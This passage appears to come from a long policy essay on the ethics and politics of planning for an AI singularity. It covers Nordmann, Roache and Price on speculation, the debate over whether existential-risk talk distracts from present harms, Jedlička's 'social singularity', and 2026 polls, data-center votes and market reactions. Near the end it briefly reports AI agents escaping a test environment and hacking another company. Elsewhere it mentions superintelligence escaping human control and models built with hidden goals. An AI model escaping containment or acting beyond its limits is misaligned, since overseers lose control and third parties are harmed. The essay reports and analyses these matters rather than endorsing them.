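Nordmann contrasts speculative ethics with the response to global warming. Governments first asked whether the warming trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. Speculative ethics skips the question of whether the event is likely. Nordmann thinks this wastes ethical concern, which he considers scarce, on "incredible futures" while less spectacular technologies change people's lives. His examples of such technologies were electrodes that alter patients' moods and tracking chips in everyday objects.

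He also argues that nobody can intelligibly imagine an improved humanity, because people can judge the improvement only by the values they have now. This is a problem for a singularity in which people themselves become superintelligent. It is a much weaker objection to one in which machines do, since people can ask who would control a machine without imagining themselves as anything other than human.

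Nordmann applied his criticism to AI in passing. Bostrom had written in a 2006 essay that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption, so it is important to consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that Bostrom was moving from "we cannot rule this out" to "this is as likely as not". He compared the move to the creationist argument that, if biologists cannot prove evolution absolutely, they should treat evolution and creationism as two unproven theories. The objection is partly unfair, because although Bostrom called the two opposite assumptions equally unwarranted, he concluded only that people should consider the possibility. Twenty years later, Claude leads about a quarter of the research work at Anthropic, and the absence of human-level AI in 2050 looks like a bigger assumption than it did then.

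The case for planning is a chain of conditionals, a form of argument that Nordmann distrusts. If AI automates research, a century of technology may arrive in a decade, and if it does, a few people may seize power for good. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly keep these conditions in view, but a reader may forget them and remember only the century of technology in a decade. Nordmann also suggests that a reasonable extrapolation can be recognised by whether it underlies research that someone is funding today. Automated AI research easily passes this test but early rules for missions to other stars do not, so his criticism rules out only some of what MacAskill and Moorhouse propose.

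### Who has to prove what

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that speculation was a red herring. She argued that if ethicists discussed only what had already happened, scientists would have no guidance while choosing what to develop. She also thought that likelihood alone should not decide what ethicists work on. They should ask where their work would protect or create the most value, and an unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough. She criticised a version of the precautionary principle, the rule that favours caution under uncertainty, because it covered only "credible" threats and so left out some risks that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would include.

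Roache pointed out that people's judgements of likelihood depend partly on whether a risk is familiar and seems controllable. A rule that admits only likely scenarios would therefore tend to exclude unfamiliar ones, however dangerous. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can raise questions and reveal values that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Nordmann and Roache agree that ethicists have limited time. He would spend it on developments whose beginnings people can already examine, and she would spend it where the most is at stake. Her standard is better in principle, because it can explain why a small chance of a disaster matters. But applying it requires some estimate of probability, and Nordmann complains that speculative ethicists have no good way to get one.

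One compromise, from an opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School, is that work on a technology should stay more theoretical the more a writer has to guess about it, because an idealised example cannot support a practical recommendation. For instance, a philosopher could study what people might owe to conscious machines, but should not yet draft a law about them. This rule is sensible for laws that would be hard to repeal, but too strict for precautions that take few resources. A government can agree on a warning signal for an intelligence explosion without knowing much about the systems that would cause it.

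Nordmann puts the burden of proof on people who raise a speculative danger, whereas Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, puts it on people who dismiss one. Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Institutions already treat some errors as worse than others. An emergency room admits many patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending one real case home is far worse. Criminal courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

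Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after a cold night had stiffened the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned about the seals for months and argued against the launch the day before, but managers overruled them. NASA's management put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that the acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone should be at most that of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights.

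The obvious objection is that anyone could then demand attention by describing a large enough disaster. Price answers that people should rely on experts to judge which warnings are serious, and that leading AI scientists, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, are among those giving this one. This answer works for loss of control over AI, which Russell has studied, but it gives less support to forecasts about constitutions or the division of income, where computer scientists have no special expertise. Setting a low bar for looking into a risk also leaves open how much a government should spend on it.

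### Whether a religious origin matters

Critics sometimes call the singularity "the rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven at the end of the world. Scholars of religion make a more careful comparison. Robert Geraci traces the popular visions of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec to Jewish and Christian ideas of apocalypse, and points out that other approaches to robots are common in Japan. DeLashmutt finds an implied theology in Kurzweil, Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler, because they expect technology to free humanity from death and even from the end of the universe. Kurzweil has also suggested that superintelligent people may engineer new universes, an act usually attributed to God. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot asks in *Software Immortals* (2012) whether the hope of living on as a computer program is science or faith.

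The resemblance is real, but it does not show that the prediction is false. Anyone can check the steps of Good's argument, and an estimate of how fast returns to research diminish is right or wrong regardless of what its author hopes. An idea's origin matters more when readers have to rely on someone's confidence. If a man expects a singularity by 2045 because he wants to live forever, his certainty is poor evidence. So is the certainty of an executive whose shares rise when people believe in the singularity, or of a critic whose research would lose funding if they did.

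A more useful test is whether the belief changes with the evidence. Singularity forecasts resemble prophecy in this respect, since believers have moved the date several times without giving up the idea. But some recent claims can be tested by measurement, such as the claim that progress will keep accelerating once AI does nearly all of a company's research.

The comparison with religion also fits Kurzweil, who promises something like salvation, better than it fits Pueyo, who describes an economy of firms that serve nobody. A defender of the comparison can reply that apocalypses include destruction too, but a pattern that covers both salvation and doom would fit almost any prediction of great change, including some that came true.

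Eden defends the debate against critics who treat it as illegitimate, including an American think tank that called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". He thinks such critics often attack film plots instead of serious arguments. Careful writers reject the idea of robots that hate people and worry instead about machines that are indifferent to them. Indifference can still cause harm, as when people who feel no malice towards pigs keep them in cramped cages because they like bacon.

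Eden also compares AI to earlier technologies that experts restricted before any disaster occurred. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference in California called for a pause in certain genetic experiments and drew up safety guidelines for the rest. Eden admits in a footnote that the risks discussed at Asilomar were overwhelmingly immediate, while human-level AI was not expected for at least another fifteen years. The comparison is therefore weakest on the point that Nordmann raises. Eden adds that nobody in his conference track wanted to ignore the risks of AI, but people who find the subject absurd are unlikely to attend a conference on it. His defence shows that the singularity deserves a hearing, but that alone doesn't justify funding work on it.

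### What distraction could mean

The charge that superintelligence distracts from present problems was familiar well before ChatGPT. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the same complaint. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems, such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy.

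The simplest form of the objection is that attention is limited, so attention to a speculative future leaves less for present harms. A stronger form is that warnings about the future benefit the companies causing those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes how this is supposed to work. A warning that AI could end the world also advertises how powerful the product is, which attracts investment. It gets executives invited to discussions about regulation, where they can recommend that companies regulate themselves, and it moves the discussion towards systems nobody has built yet. Thorstad, who doubts there will be an intelligence explosion, adds that politicians can use talk of future risks to hide their failure to deal with present ones.

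The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further. Their paper attributes the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, to a group of movements they call TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises their argument that the values behind AGI go back to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that many of that movement's discriminatory attitudes survive among the people who now build AI. They also argue that these developers' systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the developers avoid accountability.

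If Gebru and Torres are right, the imagined future distracts from present harms, and companies also use it to justify causing them. This is the most serious version of the objection, because it would hold even if attention and money were unlimited.

Part of Gebru and Torres's argument is about origins and has the same limits as the comparison with religion. Eugenic roots would be a good reason to examine what AI developers assume about intelligence and whose interests they leave out, but they would not show that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Gebru and Torres also have a practical argument that does not depend on history. They point out in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, that engineers can test a system built for a specific use, but nobody can properly test the safety of a system with no defined purpose. Many people who fear superintelligence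 would agree, and would also conclude that companies should not be racing to build it.

The argument also doesn't apply to everyone who wants to plan. Hughes wanted a social wage and democratic control of dangerous AI, and Pueyo wanted a smaller economy. Ohm thinks a singularity is unlikely but still wants limits on powerful companies. A government could adopt any of these proposals without accepting a philosophy about the far future.

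Whether planning distracts from present harms depends on what it is supposed to take away, and each version needs its own evidence.

| What planning might take away | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Attention | People worry less about present harms after hearing about future ones |
| Money | Funders cut, or fail to increase, support for work on present harms |
| Research talent | Researchers who would have studied present harms study future ones instead |
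| Law | Legislators delay or drop bills on present harms |

### An experiment on attention

Only the claim about attention has had a large experimental test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

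One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

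The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings. The researchers adjusted the P-values for the many hypotheses they tested, and by convention a P-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
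| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms would have fallen. Six of the seven ratings rose, although only one increase was significant. The seventh, the impact of immediate harm in the second experiment, fell by 0.42 points and only just missed significance. The third experiment did not repeat that result, and it was the better test because it had more participants and each rated every harm instead of one chosen at random. In every group in the third experiment, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate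 harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that a frightening headline makes people forget about bias or lost jobs, but they do not justify a title as firm as "do not distract". Participants saw five headlines once, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. Participants could also rate every harm nine out of ten, so they never had to choose between harms. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

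Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaign messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern about AI rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Money, talent and law

Public concern and public spending can move separately. Voters might stay just as worried about biased software while a ministry moves its five AI specialists to a new unit on superintelligence. A foundation can change its grants without telling anyone. People can rate both issues as serious in a survey, but staff time and a legislative committee's hearing days are limited.

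Swoboda and colleagues examine the claim that talk of existential risk brings more investment into AI. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it could have increased both investment and fear. This is plausible, but the figure measures investment in building AI, so it is little evidence about funding for work on AI's harms. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding and that public interest in the subject had held steady or grown. This doesn't rule out some distraction, since funding might have grown faster without the talk of existential risk. A better test would compare how the same funders divided their grants before and after they became interested in superintelligence.

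The evidence on research talent is thinner still. A researcher who spends a year on one problem cannot spend it on another, so there must be some loss unless the same work helps with both. A Future of Life Institute post (2018) gives two examples of work that does: interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output, and research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. But there are no good figures on how much of the field's work overlaps in this way, or on what researchers would otherwise have done.

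There is more evidence from legislation, though the examples are from 2023 and 2024. Governor Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in the same year he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks. He complained that it concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. The British government did emphasise existential risk at its AI Safety Summit in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues think this is natural for an international meeting, much as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than local air pollution.

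According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The same article argues that neither side pays enough attention to poorer countries, where misinformation could do much more harm.

These cases show that governments can act on present harms while other people warn about future ones. They cannot show how often a bill on present harms went unwritten for lack of time, because nobody has counted such bills. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, while accepting that some distraction may occur. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the examples. The claims about money,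 talent and law can fairly be called unsupported, though they have not been refuted.

Swoboda and colleagues' reply to the suspicion about companies is less convincing. They argue that a company would be foolish to draw attention to future dangers, because frightened voters would demand more regulation now. But a company might welcome rules that apply only to systems it has not built, especially if they replaced rules on its current products. Swoboda and colleagues accept that such a proposal could distract from present harms, but say that politicians had not taken this approach at the time of writing. Whether a bill has this effect depends on its details, so critics would do better to examine when its duties begin than how alarming its supporters' warnings are.

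### Taking "near-term" and "long-term" apart

Several scholars think the two camps have misdescribed their disagreement. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that each side needs the other's work. Policies and habits of cooperation established now will affect what people can do about more advanced systems, so anyone worried about the distant future should care about present regulation. People concerned with present harms can use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

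Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, question the labels themselves. They find that writers use "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they would be. Each is a matter of degree, and an issue can be near on one scale and far on another. A rough placement of four issues might look like this:

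| Issue | AI required | How long effects might last | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased software that decides who gets a loan | Existing | Generations, if it entrenches inequality | High for the bias, lower for its long-run effects | Serious for many people |
| Data collection that changes what people expect to keep private | Existing | Decades | Moderate | Unclear |
| A coup that relies on loyal military robots | More advanced | Possibly permanent | Low | Very high |
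| Superintelligence that escapes human control | Far more advanced | Permanent | Disputed | Up to human extinction |

The first two rows show why Prunkl and Whittlestone object to having only two categories. Existing AI can have effects that last for generations, but researchers who study present systems tend to look at immediate harm, and those who study the far future tend to look at advanced systems. Both groups can then pay too little attention to the lasting effects of existing AI and to the next five to ten years, which Prunkl and Whittlestone call the medium term.

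The labels also lead people to answer arguments that nobody made. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not require it to come soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the actual disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was over whether work on the problem was important and could achieve anything yet. The AI researcher Andrew Ng was closer to the point when he compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars. His comparison is about how certain the problem is and how useful it is to work on it now. It fails if researchers can already study early versions of the problem, as they do when they build models with hidden goals.

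Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, would replace the division between near-term and long-term factions with one between people who develop AI out of intellectual interest and people who care mainly about its effects on society. The second group could then work together to change attitudes among AI researchers, make systems safer, and support policies that help both now and later. This may be optimistic, because Gebru and Torres do not regard the AGI companies' safety staff as allies who differ from them only in the time frame they focus on. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest separating the assessment of a risk from the politics around it. A critic could then accept that a danger is real and still object to who invokes it and for what purpose.

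The two camps could also cooperate without settling their differences. *Bridging the gap* borrows the legal idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. For example, both camps might want independent experts to examine the most capable models before companies release them. One camp would want them to look for discrimination and fraud, and the other for secret loyalties that could help someone stage a coup.

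If enough measures were like this, there might be no need to plan for superintelligence separately. Swoboda and colleagues consider a version of this argument, in which AI can become catastrophic only through human recklessness, ignorance or malice, which societies already have good reasons to restrain. They reply that people may need to study the extreme scenarios to learn which kinds of recklessness matter most. The reply works for secret loyalties, which an ordinary check for bias would be unlikely to find.

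Reducing present harms and preparing for future AI still conflict when a measure helps with only one of them. Removing racist material from a model's training data may reduce discrimination now, but under some accounts of existential risk it would do nothing to stop a system from escaping control. A regulator that could fund only one team would have to choose between these aims. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal to start an intelligence explosion sooner creates a sharper conflict, because people already losing work to AI would have less time to find other work.

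## How the expectation of a singularity changes politics before it arrives

A forecast of a singularity can change politics even if it is wrong, because people act on what they expect. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences built a theory on this point in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He distinguishes the technological singularity, which is the arrival of a certain kind of AI, from the social singularity, a break in social life caused by people expecting that AI to arrive. Most writers treat the two as one event, but the social break could come first and might prevent the technological one.

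For Jedlička, a social singularity begins only when responses to the expected technology become strong enough to redirect the development, use or governance of AI. A protest, backlash or delayed regulation therefore counts only if the expectation of a singularity helped to cause it and it changed what companies or governments do with AI. In one passage he also includes reactions to the technology's "actual emergence", but the term would then cover almost any large social effect of AI.

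### Beliefs that make themselves true or false

Jedlička illustrates the power of belief with a bank run, an example from the sociologist Robert Merton. Suppose a sound bank owes its depositors $100 million. It has $10 million in cash and loans worth $95 million, so it could repay everyone if it had time. A false rumour that the bank is failing makes all the depositors ask for their money at once. The bank has to sell its loans in a hurry at 80 cents on the dollar, which leaves it with $86 million. That is too little to pay everyone, so the rumour has come true.

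Expectations about AI could work the same way. If investors believe that AI will soon do most research, they pay for more chips and more researchers, and AI advances faster than it otherwise would. Voters also act on beliefs. Jedlička remarks that whom the public blames for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused it.

A prediction can also defeat itself. People who dread a singularity and think it is near may demand laws or organise strikes that prevent it. As a simple example, suppose that more alarming forecasts provoke more resistance, so that:

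actual chance of a singularity = 60% − half of the forecast chance

A forecast of 60% then cuts the actual chance to 30%, and a forecast of 20% leaves it at 50%. Only a forecast of 40% stays accurate after people hear it. Real forecasters cannot do this calculation, because nobody knows how strongly people would resist, or whether the forecast would attract more investment instead.

If a warning about the singularity led people to prevent it, the warning would later look like a false alarm. Believers could therefore excuse any failed prediction by saying that the warning worked, so they should have to show that somebody acted on it. This excuse does not work for Good's guess of 1978, since there is no sign that fear of his machine stopped anyone from building it. Jedlička also allows for the opposite case, in which people ignore the warnings and the singularity comes anyway.

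### From expectation to conflict

People who share an interpretation of a technology may organise around it, and their opponents may organise in response, which Jedlička calls mobilisation and countermobilisation. Marx, for example, predicted a conflict between workers and the owners of capital. Political movements adopted his theory and others formed to fight them, so the prediction helped cause the conflict. With AI, Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence. He sees early signs of resistance in hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and the American screenwriters' strike over rules on AI.

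Path dependence means that early choices limit later ones. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others. Jedlička expects similarly lasting effects from early decisions about AI, such as whether companies publish their models and which instructions they train them to obey.

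Political systems will also respond differently. Jedlička thinks the European Union's tradition of social protection may help it absorb job losses, while China's government can control both the technology and what people hear about it. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. He therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places, and the conflicts to differ too.

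The last two mechanisms, attachment and reactance, are psychological. Attachment is the bond that people form with someone who responds to them and comforts them. Jedlička cites a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children became attached within days to warm, touchable robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People might form stronger bonds with robots that talk, and so become a constituency that defends AI. Reactance, the urge to win back freedom that feels threatened, works in the other direction. Someone raised or supervised by a machine might come to resent it.

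These mechanisms make a smooth future less likely, but not all of them support the idea of a social singularity. Attachment requires machines that people already use, and a technical standard can last for decades without anyone expecting superintelligence. Interpretation and mobilisation matter most to the theory because they can operate before the technology exists.

### What the gradual scenarios leave out

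Jedlička developed the theory as a criticism of two scenarios in which people slowly lose control of society. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption accumulate and reinforce one another until society collapses. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people lose influence as economies, cultures and states stop needing them.

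Jedlička objects that both scenarios include only positive feedback, in which one problem makes another worse, and leave out negative feedback, in which a worsening problem provokes a response that slows it down. People notice what is happening to them, and in the past they have fought back. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues barely discuss revolt because they assume that AI-equipped security forces would prevent it.

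The criticism is fair, but the historical examples don't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues can also reply with their argument that negative feedback weakens as people lose their economic importance. If they are right, resistance has to come early, while firms and governments still depend on people. That makes expectation more important, because only people who foresee the loss would resist in time.

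A larger weakness is that the theory, as it stands, would fit a boom, a crash, a ban or an arms race, so none of them could refute it. Jedlička partly admits this, since he has not turned the mechanisms into a systematic procedure for building scenarios and leaves it to later research to specify when each mechanism becomes decisive. The theory is still useful for asking what caused a particular event, and there are several to examine from the autumn of 2026.

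### What the polls measured

Fear of advanced AI was common in the United States by then. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

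Neither result shows that people expect a singularity, because fear of unemployment or of criminals using chatbots could produce much of the same concern. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. In a poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about AI in other ways.

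The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll taken in mid-September, just after current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI might kill everyone. In that poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and another 46% saw a significant or moderate risk. The warnings may have raised these figures, but a single poll cannot show by how much.

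Polls that repeat a question show little change since 2023. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and was still 52% in June 2026. The share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do them more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in September, after a summer of alarming news. These questions are about daily life, so they could miss a growing fear of extinction. But they suggest that talk of superintelligence had not caused a general panic about AI.

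### Why voters rejected data centers

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures, with voters favouring limits in 40. *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), by the pollster Lundry, counts 47 measures, with voters favouring limits in 46. Median support for the restrictions was about 77%.

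Some observers think these voters were really trying to stop AI. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, quotes an analyst saying that opponents see data centers as "the embodiment of AI". Bove also reports a survey in which only 8% of opponents lived near a data center. This is weak evidence about their motives, because only 8% of all respondents knew they lived near one. The blog post *the american people really hate data centers* makes a better argument, that data centers have become less popular than coal plants even though coal plants do much more physical harm to their neighbours.

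When people explain their own opposition, they mostly mention local drawbacks. The three 2026 surveys in the table used different questions, so their results are only roughly comparable.

| Survey | Most common concern | Concerns about AI itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April | Use of resources, 50% | 14% to 27% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | Water or the environment, 32% | Distrust or dislike of AI, 18% |
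| TrueDot, October | Higher electricity bills, 23% | Harms from AI, 15% |

Gallup let opponents answer in their own words. The range for AI comes from Masley, a blogger who fears advanced AI but thinks it plays only a small part in this backlash. He gives a range because Gallup's two categories of complaint about AI may overlap. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports the September figures, and Lundry reports TrueDot's. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey, so its results deserve some caution. Even the people who named AI may have been thinking of misinformation or lost jobs, so the group who feared a singularity was probably even smaller.

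People do not always know their own motives, but other evidence also suggests that fear of AI is not the main reason they oppose data centers. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to be significant. Heavy users of AI were also far less likely to expect harm than people who never used it (29% against 54%), yet the two groups opposed data centers almost equally (60% and 64%). If fear of AI were the main cause, heavy users should have objected much less.

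Opposition to data centers also grows when they are closer to home. Lundry cites a poll of New Jersey voters who split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Someone who wanted to prevent superintelligence would have no reason to care where the data centers were built. However, the September survey asked about data centers "to support artificial intelligence" anywhere in the country, and 61% were opposed. Naming AI may have made the answers more negative, so concern about AI probably contributed to the opposition.

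Electricity bills are only one of the local objections to data centers. A spring poll reported in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) found that worries about quality of life in a community mattered twice as much as electricity prices. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement against data centers to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility and demanded a say in what companies built near them.

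Masley can also explain why data centers are less popular than coal plants. Voters had read years of stories about their water and power use, some of them wrong. One widely repeated claim was that data centers had raised household bills by 267%, but the figure was for a wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a nuclear plant that had closed. Voters acted on what they believed about the buildings, which is the interpretive mechanism Jedlička describes, but those beliefs were mostly about water and bills and had little to do with superintelligence.

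Mobilisation worked much as he predicts, too. *Data Centers Are on the Ballot* (Clark, 2026) describes an Ohio committee, founded by a Republican and a left-leaning independent, that drew support from people worried about farmland, local control and electricity bills. The industry and its allies lost almost everywhere, although they outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to one opposition group's estimate reported by Capital B.

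Estimates of how much the issue affected other races depend on how pollsters asked. In an experiment that Lundry describes, TrueDot split its sample randomly in half. In one half, 57% of voters said candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote a lot or somewhat. The figure was 33% in the other half, where voters were first asked whether the issue had influenced them at all. Lundry concludes that the election was about the cost of living, and that data centers were something voters could see and vote against.

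The expectation of a singularity therefore mostly did not cause the ballot measures, but the measures may still affect how one develops. Many set a limit of about 25 megawatts. The National Law Review notes that voter-approved rules can be harder to undo than ordinary local laws, and that sites with permits and power are becoming more valuable because new competitors will find it harder to build. A vote against large technology companies could thus extend the lead of those that already have the most of these sites. It could also slow an intelligence explosion by limiting the supply of chips in use, even if few voters had that in mind.

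### Falling shares and a public accusation

Shares tied to AI fell sharply two days after the election. Nishant and Valetkevitch (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, report that an index of chip companies fell as much as 11.2% during the day and that Nvidia lost 9%. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory would delay data centers, and UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses threatened about 30% of the capacity due to open in the United States in 2028. Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller companies to borrow, and many investors doubted that AI would earn back what companies were spending on it.

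None of these worries depends on believing in a singularity, or on ceasing to believe in one. Some investors may have bought AI shares because they expected superintelligence, but expecting ordinary profits would have been reason enough. The fall does resemble Merton's bank run in that lenders who come to fear a default, and charge more for new loans as a result, make a default more likely. The cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, rose to a record.

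Fear of self-improving AI motivated the statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that the statement accused Anthropic of warning that such AI "could concentrate power and escape human control" while racing to build it first. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, more than 1,000 people eventually signed. They also objected to the company's present conduct, such as its lobbying. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* adds that in February Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. Some signatories want faster AI progress, so they cannot all have shared the same fear.

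The expectation of a singularity prompted the statement, but the statement has had no evident effect so far. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day. Its share filing had presented self-improvement as an attraction, describing a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The expectation that led critics to protest may therefore also have encouraged investors to buy.

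The events of September are a better candidate for a social singularity. The heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development so that regulation could catch up. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled a model release planned for October over safety concerns, and that major companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal and external reviews. The background included actual incidents as well as warnings about future AI. In one incident, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company. A voluntary agreement and a cancelled release are also small changes compared with the break in society that Jedlička has in mind.

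### Why a sceptic might still plan

A government that thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible still has to deal with voters, investors and rival states that expect one. It may also face anger that has little to do with AI's real effects. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) quotes Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, who predicts a "real populist backlash" if unemployment moves by two percentage points and people think AI is the cause. Technology executives' forecasts of mass unemployment make it easier for people to blame AI for layoffs that have other causes.

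A sceptic could therefore want better statistics on why firms cut jobs, support for people who lose their jobs for any reason, and clear rules on who pays for a data center's electricity, since none of these depends on the forecasts being right. Residents may also want more influence over decisions. Lundry reports that in TrueDot's survey, 28% of voters said that politicians who weren't listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who named the data centers themselves. But new procedures alone may not satisfy people, since ballot measures that only changed how towns approve projects did much worse than bans.

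### How talk of a singularity can do harm

Sceptics also have reason to worry about the forecasts themselves. There is little evidence so far that the forecasts cause panic. In the survey reported by CBS News, most people wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which suggests a more serious danger than panic, that forecasts of a decisive lead could start or intensify a race.

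Suppose two countries can each develop AI carefully or race. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of them.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both are careful, so neither has a reason to race as long as it trusts the other. But if one thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will race, racing becomes its better choice. If the rival reasons the same way, both race and end up with 2 instead of 4. As in the bank run, mistrust alone can produce the outcome both fear.

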